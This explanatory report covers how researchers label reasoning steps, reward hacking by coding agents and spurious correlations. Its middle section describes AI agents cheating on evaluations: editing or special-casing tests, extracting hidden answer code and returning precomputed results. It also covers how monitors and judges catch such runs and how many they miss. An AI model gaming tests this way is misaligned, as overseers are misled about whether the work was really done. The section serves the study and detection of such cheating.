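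Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method. To join the main phase, labellers had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The test measured agreement about which steps were incorrect, so it doesn't show how consistently labellers separated positive steps from neutral ones, which is the distinction that matters most for dead ends.

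### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A labeller reading a step often can't tell yet whether it will lead anywhere, so the rating has to depend on whether the step was worth trying. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models to subjects beyond mathematics, a step can get the top rating, GOOD, even if it turns out to go in the wrong direction, as long as it was a logical approach. A correct step that only restates earlier information gets the middle rating, OK.

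The instructions for PRM800K's labellers are similar. A sensible attempt can earn the top rating even if it fails, partly so that models learn to recover from failed attempts. A step that leads straight into an obvious dead end is rated negative. The rating for the same kind of step can also change as a solution goes on. If the problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, working out the last digits of the first few powers counts as progress, but if the model continues the list long after the pattern is visible, it is stalling and the extra steps are rated neutral.

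*AutoPRM* (2024) uses a stricter rule from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues. A step is a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect, or if the solver can no longer reach the right solution without revising that step. A sensible attempt that fails might count as an error under this rule, because the solver has to revise it. Every later step is then labelled "incorrect" too, including the one that revises the attempt.

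Tolerating unproductive steps can also stall a solution. In the first phase of PRM800K, the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Lightman and colleagues found that this often produced endless runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress".

Researchers often merge the neutral steps with the positive ones. When Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose between solutions, it did best when they counted neutral steps as positive. Other groups trained reward models on only two classes. PRM800K records many steps that were correct but unproductive, but merging the classes discards much of that information.

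### Scoring a step by its continuations

Human labels for difficult mathematics are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic score based on a step's "potential to deduce the correct answer". A second model, called the completer, is given the solution up to and including that step and finishes it several times. A program then compares each final answer with the known correct one.

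If the completer produces $N$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step's soft label is the share of answers that are right:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(a_j = a^*)$$

A step's hard label is 1 if at least one continuation from that step reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions.

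Suppose that 6 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and only 1 of 8 succeeds after it. The soft score drops from 0.75 to 0.125, which is strong evidence that the step did harm, whereas a drop from 6 successes to 4 could easily be chance. The hard label is 1 both before and after the step, because one success is enough. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their main reward models on hard labels, so they would have counted this step as good.

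The hard label for such a step also depends partly on luck. If the completer's true chance of success after the step is one in eight, all eight continuations will fail about 34% of the time, and the step will then be labelled 0.

One remedy is to judge each step against the one before it, as *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does for reasoning about software tests. It gives a step a positive label only if the step's score is high enough relative to the previous step's, so a drop from 6 successes to 1 would count against the later step.

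Neither method detects a wrong step that the model later repairs. For example, a solution might include the step "17 × 6 = 112", when the correct product is 102. If the completer corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer in five of the eight continuations, the step gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of 1.

More false steps will therefore be labelled good if the completer is good at repairing errors or makes more attempts. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing an error, at least one of four will do so 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared the hard labels with their own labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. With their largest completer, accuracy reached 86% at four continuations and then declined as they added more, which they attributed to false positives. The 86% is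 hard to judge without knowing how many of the 160 steps were correct, because labelling every step good can also score well when few steps are wrong.

The automatic score can also be too low. On a hard problem, a weak completer may fail all eight attempts to finish the solution, even from a correct and necessary step. *SCAN*, which proposes a way to clean up such labels, reports that completers both underestimate and overestimate the correctness of steps.

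Still, labels with many errors can be useful for training. When Wang, Li and colleagues used their reward model to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. With a reward model that judged whole solutions, accuracy rose to 31.3%.

### How often experts agree about the first error

To compare labelling methods, researchers need reliable labels to check them against. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first error in each model-written solution, or to confirm that there was none. These experts hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers did not have.

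Three experts checked each solution. If those three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The table describes the 3,400 that remained.

| Source of problems | First three experts agreed (solution has an error) | First three experts agreed (no error) | Solutions with a right answer that contain an error |
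|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement was lower for solutions with errors partly because the experts had to name the same step, and solutions to the harder problems had about nine steps on average. The table overstates agreement because it leaves out the discarded solutions. When those are included, the first three experts were unanimous on somewhat less than half of the solutions.

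The last column shows a weakness in scoring steps by their continuations. On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained at least one error. A continuation can therefore reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still raise the step's score, which probably happens more often on harder problems.

### Human, automatic and model-judge labels

Members of the same team at Alibaba then compared three ways of producing labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on labels from continuations, one on labels from a language model that judged each step, and one on PRM800K's human labels. They tested each model on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first error, and in a best-of-8 test, where it had to choose one of eight solutions written by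 another model. The best-of-8 score is the share of chosen solutions with the right answer.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. The model trained on human labels scored best on ProcessBench, despite its smaller training set, and worst in the best-of-8 test. The three models' best-of-8 scores are within one percentage point of each other, so their ranking there means less than their ranking on ProcessBench, where the gaps are much larger. Choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three models.

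Comparing people with the other two methods isn't entirely fair, because the human labels were for different solutions, written by a different model. The continuation and judge labels were for the same solutions, so comparing those two is fairer. On the Omni-MATH problems, the model trained on continuation labels found only 12.1% of the first errors and reported an error in nearly half of the correct solutions. The corresponding model trained on the judge's labels found 22.3% of the first errors and reported an error in fewer than 5% of the correct solutions.

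Wang, Li and colleagues had earlier found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K in a version of the best-of-8 test with up to 256 solutions. They suggested that PRM800K was at a disadvantage because its solutions came from GPT-4, not from the models they tested. Both results can be right, because a reward model can help to choose a solution that ends in the right answer without being good at finding errors.

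Zhang and colleagues distinguish a step's correctness from its value, which is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from that step. A process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, while a continuation score estimates its value. If a step is false but models usually repair it, a high score is wrong as a measure of correctness but may be accurate as a measure of value. The continuation score is closer to "useful" in the sense used here because it concerns the step's effect on the result, but it depends on which model continues the reasoning.

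The two automatic methods also disagreed with each other, locating the error at the same step in only about 40% of the solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on just those solutions, and it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

All of these models are now old. Even in the original ProcessBench tests, the best judge was OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that scored 87.9 without training on step labels. A current model would probably produce better labels than the judge in the table, at least on these problems.

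### Agreement about usefulness

Correctness is the easier thing to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) concerns models that answer questions by searching for documents, and its step labels come from an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B. In an audit of 50 sequences of steps, the research team agreed with 84% of its labels. A second audit compared labels with those of a frontier model and reported Cohen's kappa for each type of step:

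| Type of step | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Giving an answer | 0.82 |
| Searching | 0.52 |
| Intermediate reasoning | 0.12 |

For intermediate reasoning, the annotator had to decide whether a passage provided "new useful information". Agreement between two capable models on this question was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12. *PRO-Step* attributes this to the subjectivity of the question and notes that reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit. That makes the low agreement less damaging to its own results, but the question is very close to asking whether a step is useful or a dead end.

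People also checked the labels in the software-testing study and changed 46 of 450, or about 10%. Seeing the existing labels first may have made them less likely to change them. They would probably have disagreed with more of the labels if they had labelled the steps separately.

Some benchmarks insert errors into reasoning so that their locations are known, much as researchers plant shortcuts in training data. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the benchmark PRMBench uses a language model to alter reasoning steps, and people then verify the labels. Its error types fall under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so it covers more than whether a step is true. As with planted shortcuts, inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make themselves.

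### Which sentences change the answer

Researchers can also measure a step's effect directly. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) first uses a language model to sort the sentences of written reasoning into eight categories: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer. These categories describe what a sentence does, not whether it is good or bad.

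They then measured how much each sentence influenced the answer. They let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote something else in its place. Sometimes the replacement meant much the same as the original, so they kept only replacements that were sufficiently different. If $A$ is the final answer with sentence $S$ in place, and $A'$ is the answer when a different sentence $T$ replaces it, then

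$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between two distributions that Turner and colleagues approximated for single weights.

For example, suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of the continuations with the sentence and 30% of those without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The sentence's importance is then about 0.58. If the sentence instead lowers the success rate from 80% to 30%, its importance is about 0.53. Like the effectiveness of a weight, this score measures how much a sentence matters but doesn't distinguish useful sentences from misleading ones.

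Planning and uncertainty management had the highest average importance, above computing and recalling facts. Computing mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a computation may change the immediate answer even though an earlier plan had already made that computation inevitable. The model will probably redo a deleted computation, but it may do something else if the plan is deleted.

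In PRM800K's example, the proposal to factor both numbers into primes got a 0, even though sentences that propose a plan tend to have the most influence on what follows. A labeller who looks for visible progress may undervalue plans because the progress comes later.

These results come from only 20 solutions by one model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, although an appendix covers other reasoning models. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Plans and changes of direction may matter less on problems a model almost always solves. The researchers also left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

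That exclusion is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes many of the sentences that might count as idle. For instance, a final check that finds nothing wrong has almost no influence on the answer. Checking may still be worthwhile because it sometimes does find an error, but a label for a single check can't capture that.

Bogdan and colleagues compared their scores, which come from rewriting sentences, with two other measures. One identifies the earlier sentences that certain attention heads concentrate on. The other blocks all attention to a sentence and measures how the predictions for later sentences change. Both correlated with the rewriting scores, but only at about 0.2 on average. The researchers regard this as substantial, given that the methods measure different things and contain noise, but it is low enough that the methods will often give different results about whether a particular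 sentence matters.

### Whether an abandoned line is wasted

One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. A labeller would mark "20" as wrong, but the reasoning behind it is nearly a complete solution. A model that backtracked here could keep most of what it had written.

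Other failed attempts are useful because they eliminate a possibility. If there are four plausible substitutions and only one works, ruling one out raises the chance that the next guess is right from 25% to about 33%. With forty substitutions, the chance rises only from 2.5% to about 2.6%. The same failed attempt can therefore be useful in one problem and close to a waste of time in another.

Continuation scores could measure this if researchers applied them to the whole attempt instead of to each step. Suppose that 3 of 8 continuations succeed before a model tries a substitution, 1 of 8 succeeds while it is stuck, and 5 of 8 succeed after it turns back. Scored step by step, the attempt looks harmful and the backtracking looks very helpful. Together they raised the success rate from 3 to 5 out of 8, so the detour was useful. If the rate had only returned to 3 out of 8, the attempt would have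 been a dead end that did no harm beyond the time it took. Neither calculation accounts for the computing time used to generate the extra text, which can be considerable when a model writes thousands of words.

Most of the schemes described above can't record such a recovery. Labellers in the main phase of PRM800K stopped at the first negative step, and ProcessBench labels only the earliest error. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one that their continuation labels marked as incorrect. Stopping there is reasonable because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, a later step may follow correctly from a false premise, and it is unclear whether to call that step right or wrong. But if a model detects its error and backtracks, it does so in these later steps.

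Relative scoring handles recovery better, but it can still give a negative label to a step that helps. In the software-testing study, a step that follows a position with no successful continuations needs a score of at least 0.5 to get a positive label. If a model backtracked from such a position and raised its chances of success from 0 to 3 out of 8, that step would get a negative label.

### Whether the written steps reflect the computation

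Even a perfect label for a written step describes only the text. A model might write out a column addition, carrying digits as children learn to, while the neurons that produce each digit follow the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues described. The written steps would then be correct but would poorly describe how the model got each digit.

The experiments in *Thought Anchors* are good evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer, because replacing a sentence changed what the model concluded. They don't show that the sentence describes the model's actual reason. For example, writing "Wait, that can't be right" may make a model reconsider, regardless of what triggered the remark.

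*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) offers some evidence that written reasoning can follow an answer instead of leading to it. The researchers varied whether the final answer was visible in the prompt, and found that the models' performance depended much more on the answer than on the text of the reasoning. Models could write coherent reasoning when they had the answer, but were poor at working out the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers suggest that such reasoning may often be a rationalisation of an answer the model already knows or expects. However, showing a model the answer encourages it to rationalise, so the finding may not apply to a model that starts without one. The researchers also mostly used a single dataset.

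A better test needs questions for which researchers know something about how the model must have reached its answer. The *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* describe a test in which answering correctly requires certain known intermediate steps. A language model labels passages of the written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, and people then mark each label as correct, incorrect or unsure. In a second version of the guidelines, the question includes a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a random wrong answer. If the model gives that answer and its written steps never mention the hint, the steps have probably left out the real reason. A labeller who judged those steps one by one could find the first false claim, but could not tell from the text that the hint had produced it.

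## Where evaluators of coding agents draw the line at cheating

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and test its own programs, so evaluators have to label what it does as well as what it writes. They usually score it with an automatic check, such as running its program against a set of tests. Reward hacking means meeting the scoring criterion without doing the intended task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might change the failing test instead.

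The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. An agent receives no reward during an evaluation, but METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, treats cheating there as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On this account, "make the tests pass" is a learned heuristic. It usually leads an agent to do the task, but when the tests can be passed some other way, it is misleading as a guide to the task even though it is still useful for raising the score.

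### Clever solutions and cheats

An ingenious solution and a cheat can both earn a surprisingly high score by a method the task's designers didn't anticipate. When METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor, the submission seemed to run almost instantly because it returned an answer that the scoring system had already calculated. METR warns that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often requires knowledge of the field.

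Some cases stay ambiguous even after careful reading. In one task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to contest problems, wrongly believing the answers were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour, but it conceded that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating. In another task, agents often used software operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR couldn't tell whether the agents were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it, so it left that task out of its results.

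In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement less valid. Defining cheating by its effect on the measurement avoids questions about intention, but someone still has to say what the task was meant to measure.

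### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on what evaluators label as cheating. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured as the time a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

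In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

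| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The estimates differ because they count cheating attempts differently. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if METR discards them and 83% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures suggests a time horizon below 20 hours, while the other two methods suggest one above it.

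Each way of handling a run in which the agent cheats has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate of this size.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also warns on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. For Sol, the estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending only on how cheating is treated.

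Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR also concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### How METR finds cheating

When METR measures time horizons, it uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) claims that an agent that hacks METR's tasks gets a higher score without being detected. That may be true of the automatic scoring, but the claim leaves out the review.

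The review can only correct runs that have been flagged. In 2025, METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two hacks. The language model found two more, and the score check found one more.

The score check therefore found three of the five known hacks and the language model found four, including two that both found. If each method missed hacks independently of the other, we would expect about six in total (3 × 4 ÷ 2). The true number could be higher, because both methods might well miss a subtle hack. METR thought it might be finding far too few.

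METR (2025) later built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing such monitors. People reviewed 2,690 of them, and METR presumed the other 8,229 were benign. It estimated that 6% of those benign labels were wrong, which would be about 490 runs. By comparison, MALT has only 103 confirmed examples of unprompted reward hacking, though some of the 490 would involve other behaviour, such as giving up early.

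The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a monitor that catches 85% of them will flag 17, along with 49 of the 980 honest runs. About three quarters of its flags will be false, so people still have to check them.

### Tests that contradict the task

Evaluators need little judgement to identify cheating when honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told agents to follow the written task, so any program that passes the tests has violated it and can be labelled as cheating without further review.

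Each task has two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. A language model wrote the changes. For the 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, the researchers checked that neither the original fix nor the unchanged code would pass. They did not check this for the 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which lack standard solutions.

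In these October 2025 results, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these figures don't describe its current models.

Evaluators still have to judge what a pass means. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, a few solutions still passed, mostly because the model seemed to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests. "Cheating" describes these cases poorly, since the model never saw the test it was supposedly exploiting.

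The instructions also affect how often agents cheat. The loosest prompt told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. With this prompt, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the contest problems that had such a conflict. The rates stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests, so the contradictory instructions alone don't explain the cheating. When the prompt told agents to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

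Because the labels are known, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how often a language model recognises cheating. Two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some missed cases, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as needing to keep older settings working.

### Three ways of labelling the same runs

Most coding tasks have an honest solution, so a pass alone can't show that an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of labelling runs on 154 hard contest problems, nearly all solvable. The agents could read and edit the tests in their folder, but the researchers held back up to ten tests per problem. They treated a program as suspect if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Language models also judged each final program, and people reviewed the runs that any method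 flagged.

The table compares two of the methods with the human labels on 308 runs, half by OpenAI's Codex and half by Anthropic's Claude Code. It is based on counts published by Gabor and colleagues, who report 12 hacks, though their detailed tables imply 11.

| Method | Hacks found (of 11) | Other runs flagged | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 | 6 | 96.4% | 0.50 |
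| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 3 | 98.4% | 0.77 |

The held-out tests disagreed with people on 3.6% of the runs, and the judge disagreed with people on 1.6%. Both rates look low because hacks are rare, but the judge does clearly better on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Both methods may have missed more hacks than the table shows, because people only spot-checked the runs that no method had flagged.

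Of the five hacks that the held-out tests missed, two passed every test and the other three failed even the visible tests. In several such failures, the agent had special-cased only some of the tests, so evaluators who look for cheating only among successful runs would miss them.

Four of the judge's five disagreements with human reviewers came from nine ambiguous problems, whose tests either reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. For one problem, Claude Code calculated its results properly and then matched the exact number of decimal places that certain tests demanded. GPT-5, the judge, called this a hack, but the human reviewers disagreed because the program hadn't avoided solving the problem.

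The definition of cheating affected the results more than the judge's errors did. Gabor and colleagues put "heuristic solutions", which work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, in a separate category. A program might, for example, solve small cases properly and return a fixed answer for large ones. They regard such solutions as undesirable but not as reward hacking, and accept that one could be an agent's best effort. The GPT-5 judge labelled 4.5% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4, the model behind Claude Code, as hacks. Counting heuristic solutions as hacks would raise the share to 25.3%.

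In May 2026, Gabor and colleagues published an updated version with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time. Rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but as models solve more of a fixed set of problems, they may be hacking on harder tasks instead.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector that collects several independent verdicts from GPT-5, takes the majority, and reports the share of matching votes as its confidence. That share measures only how consistent GPT-5's verdicts are, so asking it several times doesn't settle where to draw the line at cheating.

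### What the taxonomies sort by

Some taxonomies sort shortcuts by what the agent did. Gabor and colleagues distinguish heuristic solutions, hardcoded test cases and changes to the testing procedure. Zhong and colleagues use four categories: editing the tests, special-casing them, changing how the program compares values, and keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input can produce different outputs. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often.

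Others sort cases by the weakness the agent exploited. Hamin and Edelman separate solution contamination, where an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from an environment with too few constraints. Designers can use this distinction to decide what to repair, although the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) has four levels, including surface features (such as the length of an answer), the evaluator, and the environment. Rewriting a test belongs to the environment level, and manipulating a model judge to the evaluator level.

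Categories can also overlap. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six, including "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of the reward while violating its intent. That definition also fits much of what the other five cover, so two careful annotators could easily label the same run differently.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) sorts runs by how far the agent got in cheating. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 is an "attempt", and one that scores at least 0.85 is an "exploit". An exploit that also earns the award for completing the task is a "successful exploit". As with the arithmetic neurons, a small change in a score near a cutoff can change the label.

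Separating attempts from successes matters because many attempts fail. In its own evaluations, CAISI found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, but attempts were much more common. Agents often tried to guess the secret strings that solve security puzzles, but never succeeded. Some edited test files, but the scoring system restored the files before grading. By the standard used here, these actions were dead ends, though they do show what kinds of cheating the models attempted.

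### How instructions change the label

Whether an action counts as cheating can depend on the agent's instructions. In one CAISI benchmark, agents have to attack a test server through a specified vulnerability. The original rules limited them to the information provided, which ruled out downloading the server software's source code, although CAISI thought this was reasonable because human researchers often would do it. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new rules explicitly allow the download but still forbid looking up details of the vulnerability.

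The new rules also say that an agent fails if it produces the required effect on the server without using the specified vulnerability. CAISI already counted this as cheating, but its instructions hadn't said so. Clearer rules reduced false alarms from the language models that review its transcripts. These models also became more reliable reviewers when CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

Instructions can even make reward hacking the task. One version of the prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) asks the agent to hack whenever it can, to help the developers find weaknesses in their training environments. Another version forbids hacking. Special-casing a test is therefore useful under the first prompt but against the rules under the second.

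*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking by the policy it gives to agents. The policy prohibits changing what a test expects, so doing so counts as hacking even if the agent's answer is correct. Reading the tests does not count, because the policy allows it. This definition makes the label easier to apply consistently, but it groups harmless edits with edits that hide a failure.

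An instruction can also change whether a behaviour is labelled cheating without changing the behaviour. METR tested o3 on a task where it often cheated, running it 20 times with each of several prompts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked o3 to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the increase could be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. Hacks that followed the request were harder to excuse as a misunderstanding of the task.

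## Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

METR had to decide what the task was meant to measure before it could label a run as cheating. Researchers must make a similar decision to call a correlation "spurious", but they often leave it unstated. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) sorts 287 papers by their stated or implied reasons for objecting to a correlation.

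Statistics has a standard definition. A correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, for instance because it arose by coincidence or because some third thing affects both variables. Very few of the papers relied on a causal definition like this one. Bell and Wang found four other objections much more often:

| Objection | Models should only use correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
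| It doesn't generalise | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| It isn't human-like | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| It isn't causal | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can raise several objections.

### How the papers got their labels

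Bell and Wang searched a database of academic papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 that were relevant and of reasonable quality, and added 16 that other papers often cited. Each coded these 65 papers independently. They then met to compare readings, refine the categories and agree on the labels. With a research assistant, they screened the other 513 papers and applied the same categories to the 222 they kept.

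The article doesn't report how often the two coders agreed, though they could have calculated Cohen's kappa for the first 65 papers, which they coded separately before discussing them. It also doesn't report how many people coded each of the other 222.

The coding required a lot of interpretation. Many papers never define "spurious", so Bell and Wang had to infer each objection from the paper's stated motivation. They quote McCoy and colleagues' work on word overlap as an example of the human-likeness objection, although the HANS test in that work could equally illustrate a failure to generalise. Other coders might well have narrowed or reversed the gap of only 22 papers between generalisation and relevance, but they would be less likely to change the finding that causal definitions are rare.

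The search terms also affect the counts. Papers on fairness often call the same problem "bias", and a search that included that word would probably have found more objections based on harm.

### One metal token, several objections

Bell and Wang apply the four objections to the pneumonia classifier from the start of this report. The original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University.

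Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from both. But a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule is no help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on only one hospital's scans did about as well at that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). So the higher score on the combined scans did little to help a doctor tell which patients within a hospital had pneumonia.

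The metal token is a marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. The heatmaps that highlight it came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, but accounts of the study, including Bell and Wang's, tend to say that the pneumonia model learned to detect the token. The second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

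To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

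When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks did better on new scans from those hospitals and tended to do worse on scans from Indiana. Each Indiana figure is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia. Still, one would expect this pattern if the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

All four objections apply to the token. It has nothing to do with the lungs, so it is irrelevant. It provides no information about pneumonia at a hospital outside the training data, so the correlation doesn't generalise. A radiologist wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from it. A model that relied on it might miss the disease in NIH patients, which would harm them. The correlation isn't causal either.

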